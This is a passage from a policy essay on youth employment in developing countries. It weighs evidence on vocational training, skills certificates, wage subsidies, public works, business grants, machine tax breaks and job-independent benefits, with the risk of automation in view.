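People who trained in firms found work sooner, but people who trained in schools later did better. The two groups scored about the same on a test of trade skills two to three years later, so the difference did not come from what they had learned. Alfonsi and colleagues think it came from the school certificate, which people who lose a job can show to the next employer. People trained in firms have no such proof of their skills. The researchers infer this from how quickly each group found new work, and did not test the certificate separately.

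The rates of return look excellent, but they depend on gains lasting 15 years, five times as long as the researchers measured them. Trainees earned so little to begin with that a 25 per cent gain was worth only 6.10 dollars a month, by Carranza and McKenzie's calculation. At that rate, a 470-dollar course takes more than six years to pay for itself, though it would take less time if the gain kept growing, as it did during the trial. BRAC also chose good schools and trades that were in demand, which is harder for a ministry that has to train hundreds of thousands of people.

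### Tests and bus fares in Addis Ababa

If a certificate matters as much as the lessons, certifying what people already know should also help. Abebe, Caria and colleagues (2020), in *Anonymity or Distance?*, tested this among more than 3,000 young people in Addis Ababa. One group could attend a workshop that tested their general skills, gave them a certificate with the results and taught them how to apply for jobs. Another could claim the bus fare to the city centre up to three times a week. Many employers advertise on noticeboards there, and regular trips are expensive for people in the outer districts.

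After eight months, neither group was significantly more likely to have work, but both were more likely to have better jobs. Each kind of help raised the share with a written contract by about 5 percentage points, from 17 per cent. The workshop also raised the share in permanent jobs by 6.9 points, from 12 per cent.

Four years later, the effect of the bus fares had disappeared. People offered the workshop earned 25 per cent more than those without help, although they were no more likely to be employed or to have a permanent job. They had stayed longer with one employer and used their skills at work more often. Abebe and colleagues conclude that the tests helped firms choose suitable people, while the fares only got people to the same jobs sooner. The gains went mostly to those who usually do worst in the job market. Among young people without higher education, earnings rose by an amount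 equal to about 60 per cent of the average earnings of people without help.

The workshop cost 18.20 dollars a person, so it paid for itself far sooner than training did:

| Programme | Cost per person | Gain in monthly earnings | Months needed to cover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills workshop, Addis Ababa | 18.20 dollars | 10 dollars | 2 |
| Vocational schools, Uganda | 470 dollars | 6.10 dollars | 77 |
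| Apprenticeships, Côte d'Ivoire | 2,045 dollars | 16.20 dollars | 126 |

The Ethiopian gain appeared only in the later survey, so participants waited much longer than two months for it. The certificate's contribution is less certain than the gain itself. People who scored just high enough for a higher band on the certificate seemed to earn more than those just below it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

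Similar help has worked in some other places. In South Africa, employment and earnings rose when jobseekers were given test results to show employers. In Uganda, young people about to finish a vocational course expected too much from their first job and too little from later pay rises. Mentors who had taken the same course corrected these beliefs. The trainees then turned down fewer offers and, a year later, earned 18 per cent more.

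In Jordan, by contrast, researchers tested graduates and proposed more than 1,000 matches with firms, but only nine led to jobs that lasted a month, at a cost of about 22,000 dollars per job. A certificate cannot help much if people do not want the jobs on offer. The graduates declined 28 per cent of the interviews, and when offered a job, they refused it or soon left 83 per cent of the time.

Paying for travel can have lasting effects where people know less about the jobs at their destination. A bus fare for poor villagers in Bangladesh led many to work in a city during the hungry season before the harvest, and they went back in later years without being paid to. A larger version did much less, because most of the money went to people who would have travelled anyway.

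### When one person's new job is another person's loss

A trained applicant may get a job that somebody else would have had. Economists call this displacement, and an ordinary trial cannot detect it.

Suppose 200 young people are competing for 60 jobs. Without a programme, 30 per cent of them find work. The government trains a randomly chosen half, and because employers prefer trained applicants, they hire 33 of the trained group and 27 of the others. A trial comparing the two groups would show a gain of 6 percentage points. But compared with having no programme, the trained group gained only 3 points, the untrained group lost 3, and the number of jobs did not change.

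Displacement matters less if firms have vacancies they cannot fill. It matters most where jobs are scarce, as is likely in towns where automation has reduced hiring.

None of the training trials in McKenzie's 2017 review was designed to measure displacement. Researchers in Türkiye and Colombia looked for signs of it by checking whether training worked less well where jobs were harder to find, and found no significant difference. The results of a Jordanian trial of vouchers that paid part of a graduate's wages are more worrying, because graduates without a voucher had a lower employment rate than graduates of earlier years, and some said they had competed for the same jobs as voucher holders.

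Later studies have measured displacement more directly. In Côte d'Ivoire, Crepon and Premand ran a trial with both firms and apprentices to see whether subsidised apprentices replaced other workers in the same firms. In Uganda, Alfonsi and colleagues followed about 1,500 firms and found that those offered a subsidised trainee did not employ fewer other people, during the subsidy or long afterwards. But this result covers only trainees placed in firms, not those trained in schools, who did better. The trial was also small, with about 8 participants for every 156 workers in a local trade. A national programme could train too many people for the same trade, such as plumbing.

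The best test for displacement would give help to a larger share of jobseekers in some towns than in others. If jobseekers who get no help do worse in towns where more people are helped, the programme is displacing them. Researchers have run this kind of test in France, but a trial in a developing country would need to be very large to detect effects this small.

A programme may be useful even if every job a participant gets is one that another person loses. Abebe and colleagues assume this in their model of a workshop, yet output still rises because firms get better at choosing whom to hire. But if everyone had a certificate, some of the advantage would disappear, and people with low scores might find it harder to get hired. Carranza and McKenzie also see fairness as a reason for such programmes. Most people in developing countries find work through friends and relatives or by asking employers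 directly, so a young person without connections may never hear of a good job. Giving her a chance at one can be worthwhile even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

### Do firms lack workers or do workers lack firms?

Employers often complain about workers' skills. In a 2023 survey of 41 countries by the recruitment company Manpower Group, 77 per cent of employers said they had difficulty finding suitable people, up from 31 per cent in 2010. But when researchers tracked vacancies in Jordan, firms filled nearly all of them within a few weeks. In Ethiopia, almost a third of jobseekers offered work in large industrial firms left within a month and 77 per cent left within a year, and staying caused health problems. Factories that can replace so many workers have little reason to pay for better-trained ones.

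Employers may be short of engineers or experienced technicians but not of beginners. Carranza and McKenzie think that in many countries the largest obstacle to employment is a lack of firms that want to hire. In Mexico, unemployed people who had given up looking for work were 4.6 times as likely to blame a lack of jobs nearby as a lack of skills or experience. But in a part of the country with plenty of jobs, a third of young school-leavers said lack of experience was their main obstacle.

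Job-search help can raise employment when firms are hiring. In an Indian experiment at the start of the outsourcing boom, recruiters visited rural villages and told people about jobs in call centres and back offices, and employment rose by 2.4 percentage points over three years. Of the ten search and matching schemes that McKenzie reviewed, the experiment was the only one with a significant effect on employment. The same visits would probably achieve less today, since Indian employers are advertising fewer of these jobs than earlier trends would suggest.

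### Which skills are worth teaching?

Training programmes commonly teach hairdressing, carpentry, plumbing and tailoring, but also coding, data entry and office software. Software can already do much of the work of a data-entry clerk or a junior programmer, but it cannot repair pipes. The trades in the Ugandan trial were nearly all manual, so its good results are weak evidence of how well training for office work would do.

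Digital courses may still help people find jobs, even if they do not prepare them for computing jobs. In South Africa, disadvantaged young people who learned how to use the professional networking site LinkedIn were 6.9 percentage points more likely to be employed over the following year. But in four other trials, in India and Mozambique, merely encouraging people to use job websites had little effect on employment or reduced it. Carranza and McKenzie suggest that the South Africans may have gained because they received proper training, or because employers there knew less about applicants.

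A coding course is a riskier investment. Employers say they lack people with computing skills, but in South Asia the shortfall in job advertisements has been especially large for entry-level software jobs. A course of three to six months produces beginners, and experienced developers with AI tools can now do much of what beginners used to do. Such a course makes more sense if it is tied to specific vacancies or teaches people in other occupations, such as nurses or shop managers, to use software in their own work.

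Training is also less likely to be worth its cost if the skill may become obsolete. If the Ugandan gain of 6.10 dollars a month lasted 15 years, it would total about 1,100 dollars, for a course that cost 470. But if, after the first year, there were a 10 per cent chance each year that machines would make the skill worthless, the expected total would fall to about 580 dollars. That is only about 110 dollars more than the course cost, which is little compensation for having to wait years for the gains.

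Nobody can say with confidence which skills face that risk. A training agency that relied on Frey and Osborne's 2013 forecasts might have moved young people from driving into graphic design, but freelance designers are now losing work to AI while most drivers still have their jobs. Public agencies are also slow to correct their mistakes. Researchers who studied India's vocational system describe it as centralised and too slow to keep up with new technology, with little involvement from industry.

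Teaching basic reading, writing and arithmetic is a safer choice because it does not depend on forecasting which jobs will last. A plumber needs these skills to read instructions and prepare a bill, and if demand for plumbers falls, she needs them to learn something else. The Ugandan schools took only applicants with at least seven years of education. AI makes some basic skills more useful, since a shopkeeper who asks a chatbot for advice has to understand the answer and notice when the sums are wrong. Software that reads aloud and does calculations may reduce what employers pay for basic skills alone, but people without those skills will find it harder to retrain.

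Schooling takes years and does not help a 22-year-old who needs work now. It also cannot create vacancies, as the high unemployment among Sri Lankan graduates shows. For young adults who have left school, a cheap test of what they can do is probably a better use of public money than a long course, unless an employer is waiting to hire the people who finish it.

AI tutors could make basic skills cheaper to teach, particularly where classes are large and teachers scarce. Homework marks are a poor test of whether such tutors work, because the Chinese pupils who started using AI got higher marks on homework but lower marks in exams. A better trial would give an AI tutor to randomly chosen pupils, then compare how well they and their classmates read and calculate without it.

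## Which policies raise demand for young workers?

Training and skills tests work best where firms are already hiring. Where few are, a government can try to raise demand for young workers by helping firms grow, paying them to take on beginners or hiring young people itself. It can also help self-employed people earn more, or stop giving firms tax breaks for buying machines. Researchers have run trials of wage subsidies and temporary jobs, but the evidence for the larger programmes comes mainly from the history of a few countries.

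### Three programmes for creating jobs

The private sector provides nine out of ten jobs, according to the World Bank's *Understanding Job Creation, Policy, Skills, and the Future of Work* (2026), so the Bank's strategy is to encourage firms to hire. It calls on governments to build infrastructure, including schools and clinics as well as roads and electricity, and to give firms clear rules on land, taxes and permits. It also calls on them to attract private capital, which the Bank supports with investment, guarantees and insurance against political risk.

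Chrimes and colleagues support this strategy with case studies of countries where employment grew quickly for several years. Employment in Chile grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1979 and 1992, compared with 1.9 per cent in other years. In Colombia it grew by 3.5 per cent a year between 2002 and 2008, compared with 2 per cent in other years. Both countries had reformed their economies, but other countries may have made similar reforms without creating many jobs. Colombia was also recovering from a deep recession, and Chile's military government had restricted strikes and made it easier to dismiss workers. Young people did not clearly gain. In Colombia, the share of young people working or looking for work fell steeply during the boom, and self-employment grew.

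The Bank also wants governments to concentrate on five industries that it identifies as job-creating, including farming, manufacturing and health care. It expects jobs in these industries to gain from digital technology. That is doubtful for at least farming and manufacturing, because rising farm productivity has usually reduced farm employment, and robots displaced machine operators in Vietnamese factories. Poor people also mostly work outside the five industries, according to *Jobs for the next generation*, a World Bank presentation (Gill 2026).

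Health care and schools are a safer choice. Chrimes and colleagues cite an estimate that Sub-Saharan Africa alone would need 15 million more teachers by 2030 to give every child primary and secondary schooling. That is almost a tenth of the 168 million extra jobs the region needs by 2035. But teachers need years of education, and the government has to pay their salaries every year.

Rodrik and Stiglitz (2024), in *A New Growth Strategy for Developing Nations*, argue that most new jobs will be in local services, such as shops, transport and care, because factories now need few unskilled workers. Rodrik (2026), in *The Quiet Revolution in Services*, is more hopeful about services than he was in 2015, and writes that they are already driving development across the world. Rodrik and Stiglitz propose that governments create better service jobs by bargaining with large firms to hire more people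 with little education, helping small firms become more productive, and promoting technology that makes less-educated workers more useful.

In 2018, the Indian state of Haryana made an agreement with the taxi platforms Ola and Uber. The state relaxed some regulations, gave the firms lists of unemployed young people and held job fairs for them. In return, the firms promised, without a legal obligation, to take on more young drivers. The partnership reportedly created more than 44,000 jobs in less than a year. Nobody knows how many of these drivers would have found work anyway, or how many fares they took from existing drivers.

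In Bogotá, a typical fruit and vegetable seller got up at 4.30 a.m. and spent two hours travelling to buy stock. A social enterprise called Agruppa combined these small firms' orders, bought directly from farmers and delivered to their shops. A World Bank evaluation found the idea promising, but Agruppa closed because it could not grow fast enough. The service would have raised sellers' earnings more directly than employment, although better-off sellers might eventually have hired helpers.

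Rodrik and Stiglitz also want heavy investment in clean energy and protection against climate change. They cite an estimate that developing countries other than China need to invest an extra 2 to 4 per cent of GDP a year. If every 4 dollars invested raises yearly output by 1 dollar, as they assume, this would add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth while the investment lasted. They don't expect it to create enough jobs by itself, because job losses in fossil fuels and polluting factories would offset some of the new jobs in building solar and wind plants.

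Rodrik and Stiglitz acknowledge that service industries have to grow together, because local services depend on local incomes. They expect their strategy to bring slower growth than East Asia had, though with the gains more widely shared. In a newspaper commentary, Rodrik and Sandhu add that even a programme that raised the earnings of all poor workers by 20 per cent would close less than 1 per cent of the income gap between Ethiopia and the United States.

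The ILO puts more weight on workers' rights than the World Bank does. According to a published summary, its 2026 report on youth employment calls for economic policies that create decent jobs, together with better education, apprenticeships, employment services and social protection. It also wants governments to regulate AI so that it creates opportunities instead of deepening inequality. The two institutions agree on much of this, but the Bank starts with what makes firms invest, while the ILO also considers whether the resulting jobs are secure. Neither list ranks its measures by funding priority.

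### Paying firms to hire young people

A wage subsidy pays part or all of a new worker's wages for a limited time. Firms may then risk hiring a beginner, who can learn the job during the subsidised months. If she becomes productive enough, the firm keeps her when the subsidy ends.

Groh, Krishnan and colleagues (2016) gave vouchers to randomly chosen women in Jordan who had just graduated from community colleges (*Do Wage Subsidies Provide a Stepping-Stone to Employment for Recent College Graduates?*). An employer who hired a voucher holder received the equivalent of the minimum wage for up to six months (Groh, Krishnan and colleagues, *Soft Skills or Hard Cash?*). The vouchers raised employment by 38 percentage points in the short run, far more than any training course. After they expired, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

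Groh and colleagues think the women's work was still worth less to employers than the minimum wage. Suppose the minimum wage is 300 dollars a month and a graduate's work is worth 200 at first and 250 after six months. The voucher covers her whole wage, so the firm gains at least 200 dollars a month while it lasts. Once it ends, the firm would lose 50 dollars a month by keeping her, so it lets her go even though she has become more productive.

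A South African trial had a better result. Levinsohn, Rankin and colleagues (2019), in *A youth wage subsidy experiment*, gave randomly chosen young people a voucher that their employer could claim. A year later, the recipients were 7 percentage points more likely to have a wage job than those without a voucher, and the gain lasted after the vouchers lapsed. Most of those who found work because of a voucher kept their jobs. But some may have taken jobs that other young people would have got, so a subsidy for everyone might raise employment by less.

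South Africa introduced a national subsidy, the Employment Tax Incentive, in 2014. For each eligible young worker, firms deduct an amount from the income tax they collect from their staff for the government. The scheme covers workers who earn less than 6,500 rand a month. It paid out 4.8 billion rand in the 2019/20 tax year, and the government has extended it to 2029, according to SA-TIED's *Has the Employment Tax Incentive created jobs?*, a summary from a South African research programme.

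Researchers have struggled to find an effect on employment:

- Ranchhod and Finn, in *Estimating the Effects of South Africa's Youth Employment Tax Incentive*, found no significant change in young people's chances of having a job in 2014, although the scheme cost 2 billion rand in its first year.
- *The effects of the Employment Tax Incentive on South African employment* compared firms that claimed the money with similar firms that did not. Employment did not rise significantly on average, but it did in firms with fewer than 200 workers.
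- Ebrahim and Pirttilä (2022), in *A policy for the jobless youth in South Africa*, compared eligible workers with slightly older ones on low pay and with young ones on slightly higher pay. More low-paid young people started jobs and fewer left them, but the effects were small.

The gain in small firms may not come from the subsidy. Employment of older workers, who did not qualify, also rose there, so the firms that claimed the subsidy may have been growing anyway. *Estimating employment responses to South Africa's Employment Tax Incentive* (Budlender and Ebrahim, 2021) shows that such comparisons of firms are unreliable. The results change with the years used to match the firms, even when firms that did and did not claim the subsidy had followed the same trend before it began.

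Evidence on what happens to the workers themselves is more favourable. *Persistence in employment of youth post-wage subsidy* (Fadiran, 2025) finds that subsidised workers had better job prospects than others, partly because firms kept them for the two years the subsidy lasted. Younger workers and men gained most. But firms may have hired people who would have done well anyway. A proposal published by Polity in *The Employment Tax Incentive* (2026) would replace the youth subsidy with a wage incentive that covers workers more broadly.

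The main problem with hiring subsidies is that firms also claim them for people they would have hired anyway. If firms would normally hire 100 eligible young people and hire 105 with the subsidy, the government pays for all 105, so each extra job costs 21 times the subsidy for one worker. Paying only for growth in a firm's total workforce would waste less money, but it would mostly reward firms that were already going to grow. It would also exclude a firm that automated some tasks but kept hiring beginners as older workers left.

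India introduced a hiring incentive in 2025. The number of workers for whom firms claim the money will not show how many jobs the incentive created. To measure that, researchers would need to compare eligible workers with similar people who just fail to qualify.

American evidence suggests that a subsidy can also fail because it does not influence recruitment. A federal tax credit pays up to 40 per cent of the first year's wages when firms hire disadvantaged workers, and covers more than two million hires a year. In *The Limits of Targeted Hiring Subsidies*, Jain, Mommaerts and Weaver found no effect on hiring, earnings or how long workers stayed, with estimates precise enough to rule out a large effect. The researchers think firms' fear of legal trouble is one reason.

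### Temporary jobs and public works

Governments can also create jobs directly through public works programmes, which hire people for a few weeks or months to clean streets, repair drains or plant trees. In towns with too many street traders, these jobs also help the remaining traders, because fewer of them share the same customers. The programmes should pay no more than similar private work, or they will attract people who already have jobs.

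Short-term work can also help young people find jobs later. Beam and Quimbo (2023), in *The Impact of Short-Term Employment for Low-Income Youth*, tested this in the Philippines by giving short-term work to randomly chosen students from poor families. Eight to twelve months later, these students were 4.4 percentage points more likely to have a job, a 79 per cent increase from a base of about 6 per cent. The work did not cause them to leave school. Beam and Quimbo think the experience showed employers what the students could do.

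In *Employment Exposure*, Godlonton studied people in Malawi who had a randomly assigned chance of a short-term job. The job raised their employment over the next eight months by 10.6 to 13.9 percentage points and their daily pay by 60 to 67 per cent. People who had done badly on a reading and arithmetic test gained most, and some seem to have moved from farming into clerical work.

Both results are more encouraging than the Jordanian one, where work experience did not help, possibly because the minimum wage was higher than the value of the women's work, which a reference could not change. But if a reference mainly helps employers choose between applicants, some of the gains in Malawi and the Philippines came at the expense of other jobseekers. Employers hiring for office jobs may also value experience of clearing drains less than office experience. Neither study followed people for much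 more than a year.

Public works programmes could, at little cost, give each worker a written reference that records attendance and tasks. These references would also make the programmes more useful if automation reduced hiring, because firms with fewer openings can demand more experience. Wages are the main cost of the programmes. Employing 10,000 people for 100 days at 3 dollars a day costs 3 million dollars, excluding tools and supervisors, and each new group needs new funding.

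### Grants for people who work for themselves

If firms will not hire, a government can give young people money to start or expand a business. This may suit some of them better than a factory job, since more than three-quarters of the young Ethiopians offered work in large industrial firms left within a year. Small businesses also lack money to invest, and the World Bank estimates that 70 per cent of micro, small and medium-sized firms lack access to finance.

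Suppose a 250-dollar grant buys a young tailor a sewing machine that lets her earn an extra dollar a day. After 250 working days, her extra earnings equal the grant. But if all her new customers used to go to other tailors, the town has gained little apart from lower prices or better clothes. Grants do more good where business owners can sell outside the neighbourhood or make something that people used to buy from elsewhere.

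A grant does not necessarily create jobs for anyone except the owner. In Sri Lanka, de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff offered randomly chosen tiny firms a subsidy to hire a worker and surveyed them 12 times over several years (*Labor Drops*). The firms hired more people while the subsidy lasted, and were more likely to survive. But their sales and profits did not rise, and the extra jobs did not last. If an owner cannot sell more with a subsidised helper, an equipment grant is unlikely to make her a regular employer.

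Rodrik and Stiglitz accept that most small informal businesses will never become very productive. They would offer help to all of them and expect the most ambitious owners to come forward. Their approach is probably the best way to create jobs through grants, though it will miss many of the poorest. If the aim is to reduce poverty, a government can judge grants by how much they raise incomes, even if the recipients hire no one.

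### Should governments make machines more expensive?

Tax systems can encourage firms to automate. A government that wants investment may let firms deduct the cost of a machine quickly or import it duty-free, but a firm that hires a worker formally often has to pay social security contributions on top of her wages.

The hypothetical machine that costs 12,000 dollars a year and replaces two workers shows how this affects a factory's decision. Suppose each worker earns 4,000 dollars a year, and contributions add 25 per cent. A tax break covers a fifth of the machine's cost:

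| | Two workers | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost before taxes and tax breaks | 8,000 dollars | 12,000 dollars |
| Cost to the firm | 10,000 dollars | 9,600 dollars |

The firm buys the machine and saves 400 dollars a year. The government loses 2,400 dollars through the tax break and 2,000 in contributions, and two people lose their jobs. Economists call this a distortion, because the machine costs the country more than the work it replaces. Without the tax break, the firm would keep the workers. The workers may value part of the contributions, for example as a pension, so the true gap between the two costs is somewhat smaller than it appears from the table.

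Such tax breaks probably matter most in middle-income countries. If each worker in the example earned 1,800 dollars, the two would cost 4,500 dollars with contributions, so the firm would keep them even if it could get the tax break. Subsidies for robots in China, or for AI in richer countries, are large enough to change more decisions. According to the World Bank, some Chinese cities give AI start-ups vouchers worth 140,000 to 280,000 dollars for computing power.

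Exporters have a good argument against taxes that make machines more expensive. Suppose a clothing factory employs 1,000 people and could buy machines that save a tenth of the labour in each shirt. If it buys them and keeps its orders, it needs 900 workers. If it doesn't buy them and a quarter of its orders go to Viet Nam, it needs only 750. Slower automation saves jobs only if the factory loses less than a tenth of its orders. A bakery that sells locally is much less likely to lose orders, as long as its rivals face the same taxes.

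Removing a special tax break is therefore easier to defend than imposing an extra tax on machines. It stops the government from paying for automation that would not otherwise be worthwhile, and it raises money. An extra tax would also discourage machines that are worth buying at their true cost. It would be hard to design because Brazilian evidence suggests that some factory equipment raises the employment of machine operators while robots reduce it. A tax on robots would not affect software subscriptions or an American bank that replaces its agents in Manila.

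The World Bank suggests that large firms and online platforms that gain from AI should pay fees to retrain workers. The fees might fall on firms that use AI to help beginners, unless governments could distinguish them from firms that use it to replace beginners. Rodrik and Stiglitz instead want governments to pay for technology that lets less educated workers do more, such as the software that guides community health workers in India. They call for an international effort because most inventors work in rich countries.

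### Benefits that don't depend on a job

Many developing countries give pensions, health insurance and paid leave mainly to people with formal jobs, and employers pay part of the cost. The World Bank calculates that 1.6 billion workers in low- and middle-income countries have no social protection. Separating benefits from jobs protects people who change work or never find a formal employer. Funding the benefits from general taxes instead of contributions on wages also makes formal hiring cheaper, so this is one of the few kinds of social protection that could raise demand for young workers.

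Rwanda has partly done this with EjoHeza, a voluntary savings scheme it set up in 2017. Members save by mobile phone, with no minimum contribution, and keep the same account when they change jobs or move. The government pays the running costs. The scheme took five years to reach 3 million savers. Chile combines individual unemployment accounts with a shared fund, so that workers who have saved too little can still get help.

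Savings accounts do little for a 20-year-old who has never earned enough to save. She needs government-funded support, such as a small cash transfer or subsidised health insurance. Thailand, for example, subsidises pension contributions for informal workers on low incomes.

The World Bank also proposes benefits that start automatically when jobs disappear, much as some governments in the Sahel already pay cash when early warnings signal a drought. In Niger, these payments have raised incomes and consumption. For automation, the Bank suggests triggers such as a sudden rise in unemployment claims in one occupation. That would work when firms dismiss workers, but firms often cut recruitment first, and school-leavers who have never had a job cannot claim unemployment benefit. A better trigger for young people would be a sharp fall in vacancies, which the Bank also mentions, or in the number of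 first-time workers registering for social security. Social security registrations would probably be more reliable in poor countries with few online job advertisements.

### What governments can afford

Low-income countries spend 1.6 per cent of GDP on social protection, compared with 6.4 per cent in upper-middle-income countries. Spending on programmes that help people find or keep work is much lower, at under 0.10 per cent of GDP in upper-middle-income countries and even less in lower-middle-income countries.

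In an invented African country with 20 million people and an income of 900 dollars a head, 0.10 per cent of GDP is 18 million dollars. About 500,000 young people there turn 15 each year, so the budget comes to 36 dollars each. The government could spend it in one of these ways:

| Use of 18 million dollars | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| A skills test and certificate, at the cost in Addis Ababa | All 500,000 young people, with half the money left over |
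| Vocational courses, at the cost in Uganda | About 38,000 places |
| Wage subsidies of 240 dollars a person | 75,000 workers, but only about 3,600 extra jobs if firms would have hired 100 of every 105 anyway |
| Public works at 400 dollars a person | 45,000 temporary jobs |
| Teachers or health workers at 1,500 dollars a year | 12,000 jobs, with the same bill every year |

Infrastructure costs far more. Chrimes and colleagues estimate that low-income countries need extra investment of up to 8 per cent of GDP a year for growth and climate protection. In the invented country, 8 per cent would be 1.4 billion dollars, five times its budget for social protection. Rodrik and Stiglitz assume that half the money for their proposed green investment would come from abroad, and warn that poor countries have almost lost access to private lenders.

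The World Bank suggests that governments could free up money by reducing subsidies for fossil fuels, farming and fishing, which cost about 8 per cent of GDP worldwide. Many poor households rely on cheap fuel, so governments would need to return some of the savings to them. It would also help to start with the systems that take longest to build. Togo could send emergency payments to informal workers by phone in April 2020 only because mobile money was already widespread.

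### Choosing policies without knowing how many jobs machines will take

A government cannot know how many entry-level jobs automation will remove by 2035, so the table shows how each policy would probably do in two possible futures. In the milder one, firms adopt machines and software slowly, and young people's main problem is still that there are too few firms. In the harsher one, factories and offices recruit fewer beginners every year, and foreign clients use software for work they would otherwise have sent to poorer countries. The assessments for the harsher future rest mostly on reasoning, because researchers ran the trials while automation was still rare in most of these countries.

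| Policy | Few entry-level jobs lost | Many entry-level jobs lost | Helps in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable power, roads and clear rules for firms | Lets firms grow and hire | Still helps new firms, but also makes machines more worthwhile | Yes, though less in the second |
| More teachers and health workers | Creates jobs and better services | The same, as long as the state can pay | Yes |
| Help for local service firms | Raises earnings and some hiring | Works less well if customers lose income | Yes, modestly |
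| Wage subsidies for all young workers | Mostly pays for hires firms would make anyway | Too small to compete with much cheaper software | No |
| Public works with a written reference | Useful in slumps and poor towns | Provides income and a first reference | Yes, on a small scale |
| Grants for the self-employed | Help owners who can find new customers | Markets become crowded, so gains shrink | Partly |
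| Ending special tax breaks for machines | Raises revenue and changes few decisions | Slows automation that saves little | Yes, with care for exporters |
| An extra tax on machines | Discourages useful investment | Saves some local jobs but loses export orders | No |
| Benefits not tied to a formal job | Protect informal workers and can make hiring cheaper | Also support people whom firms no longer hire | Yes |
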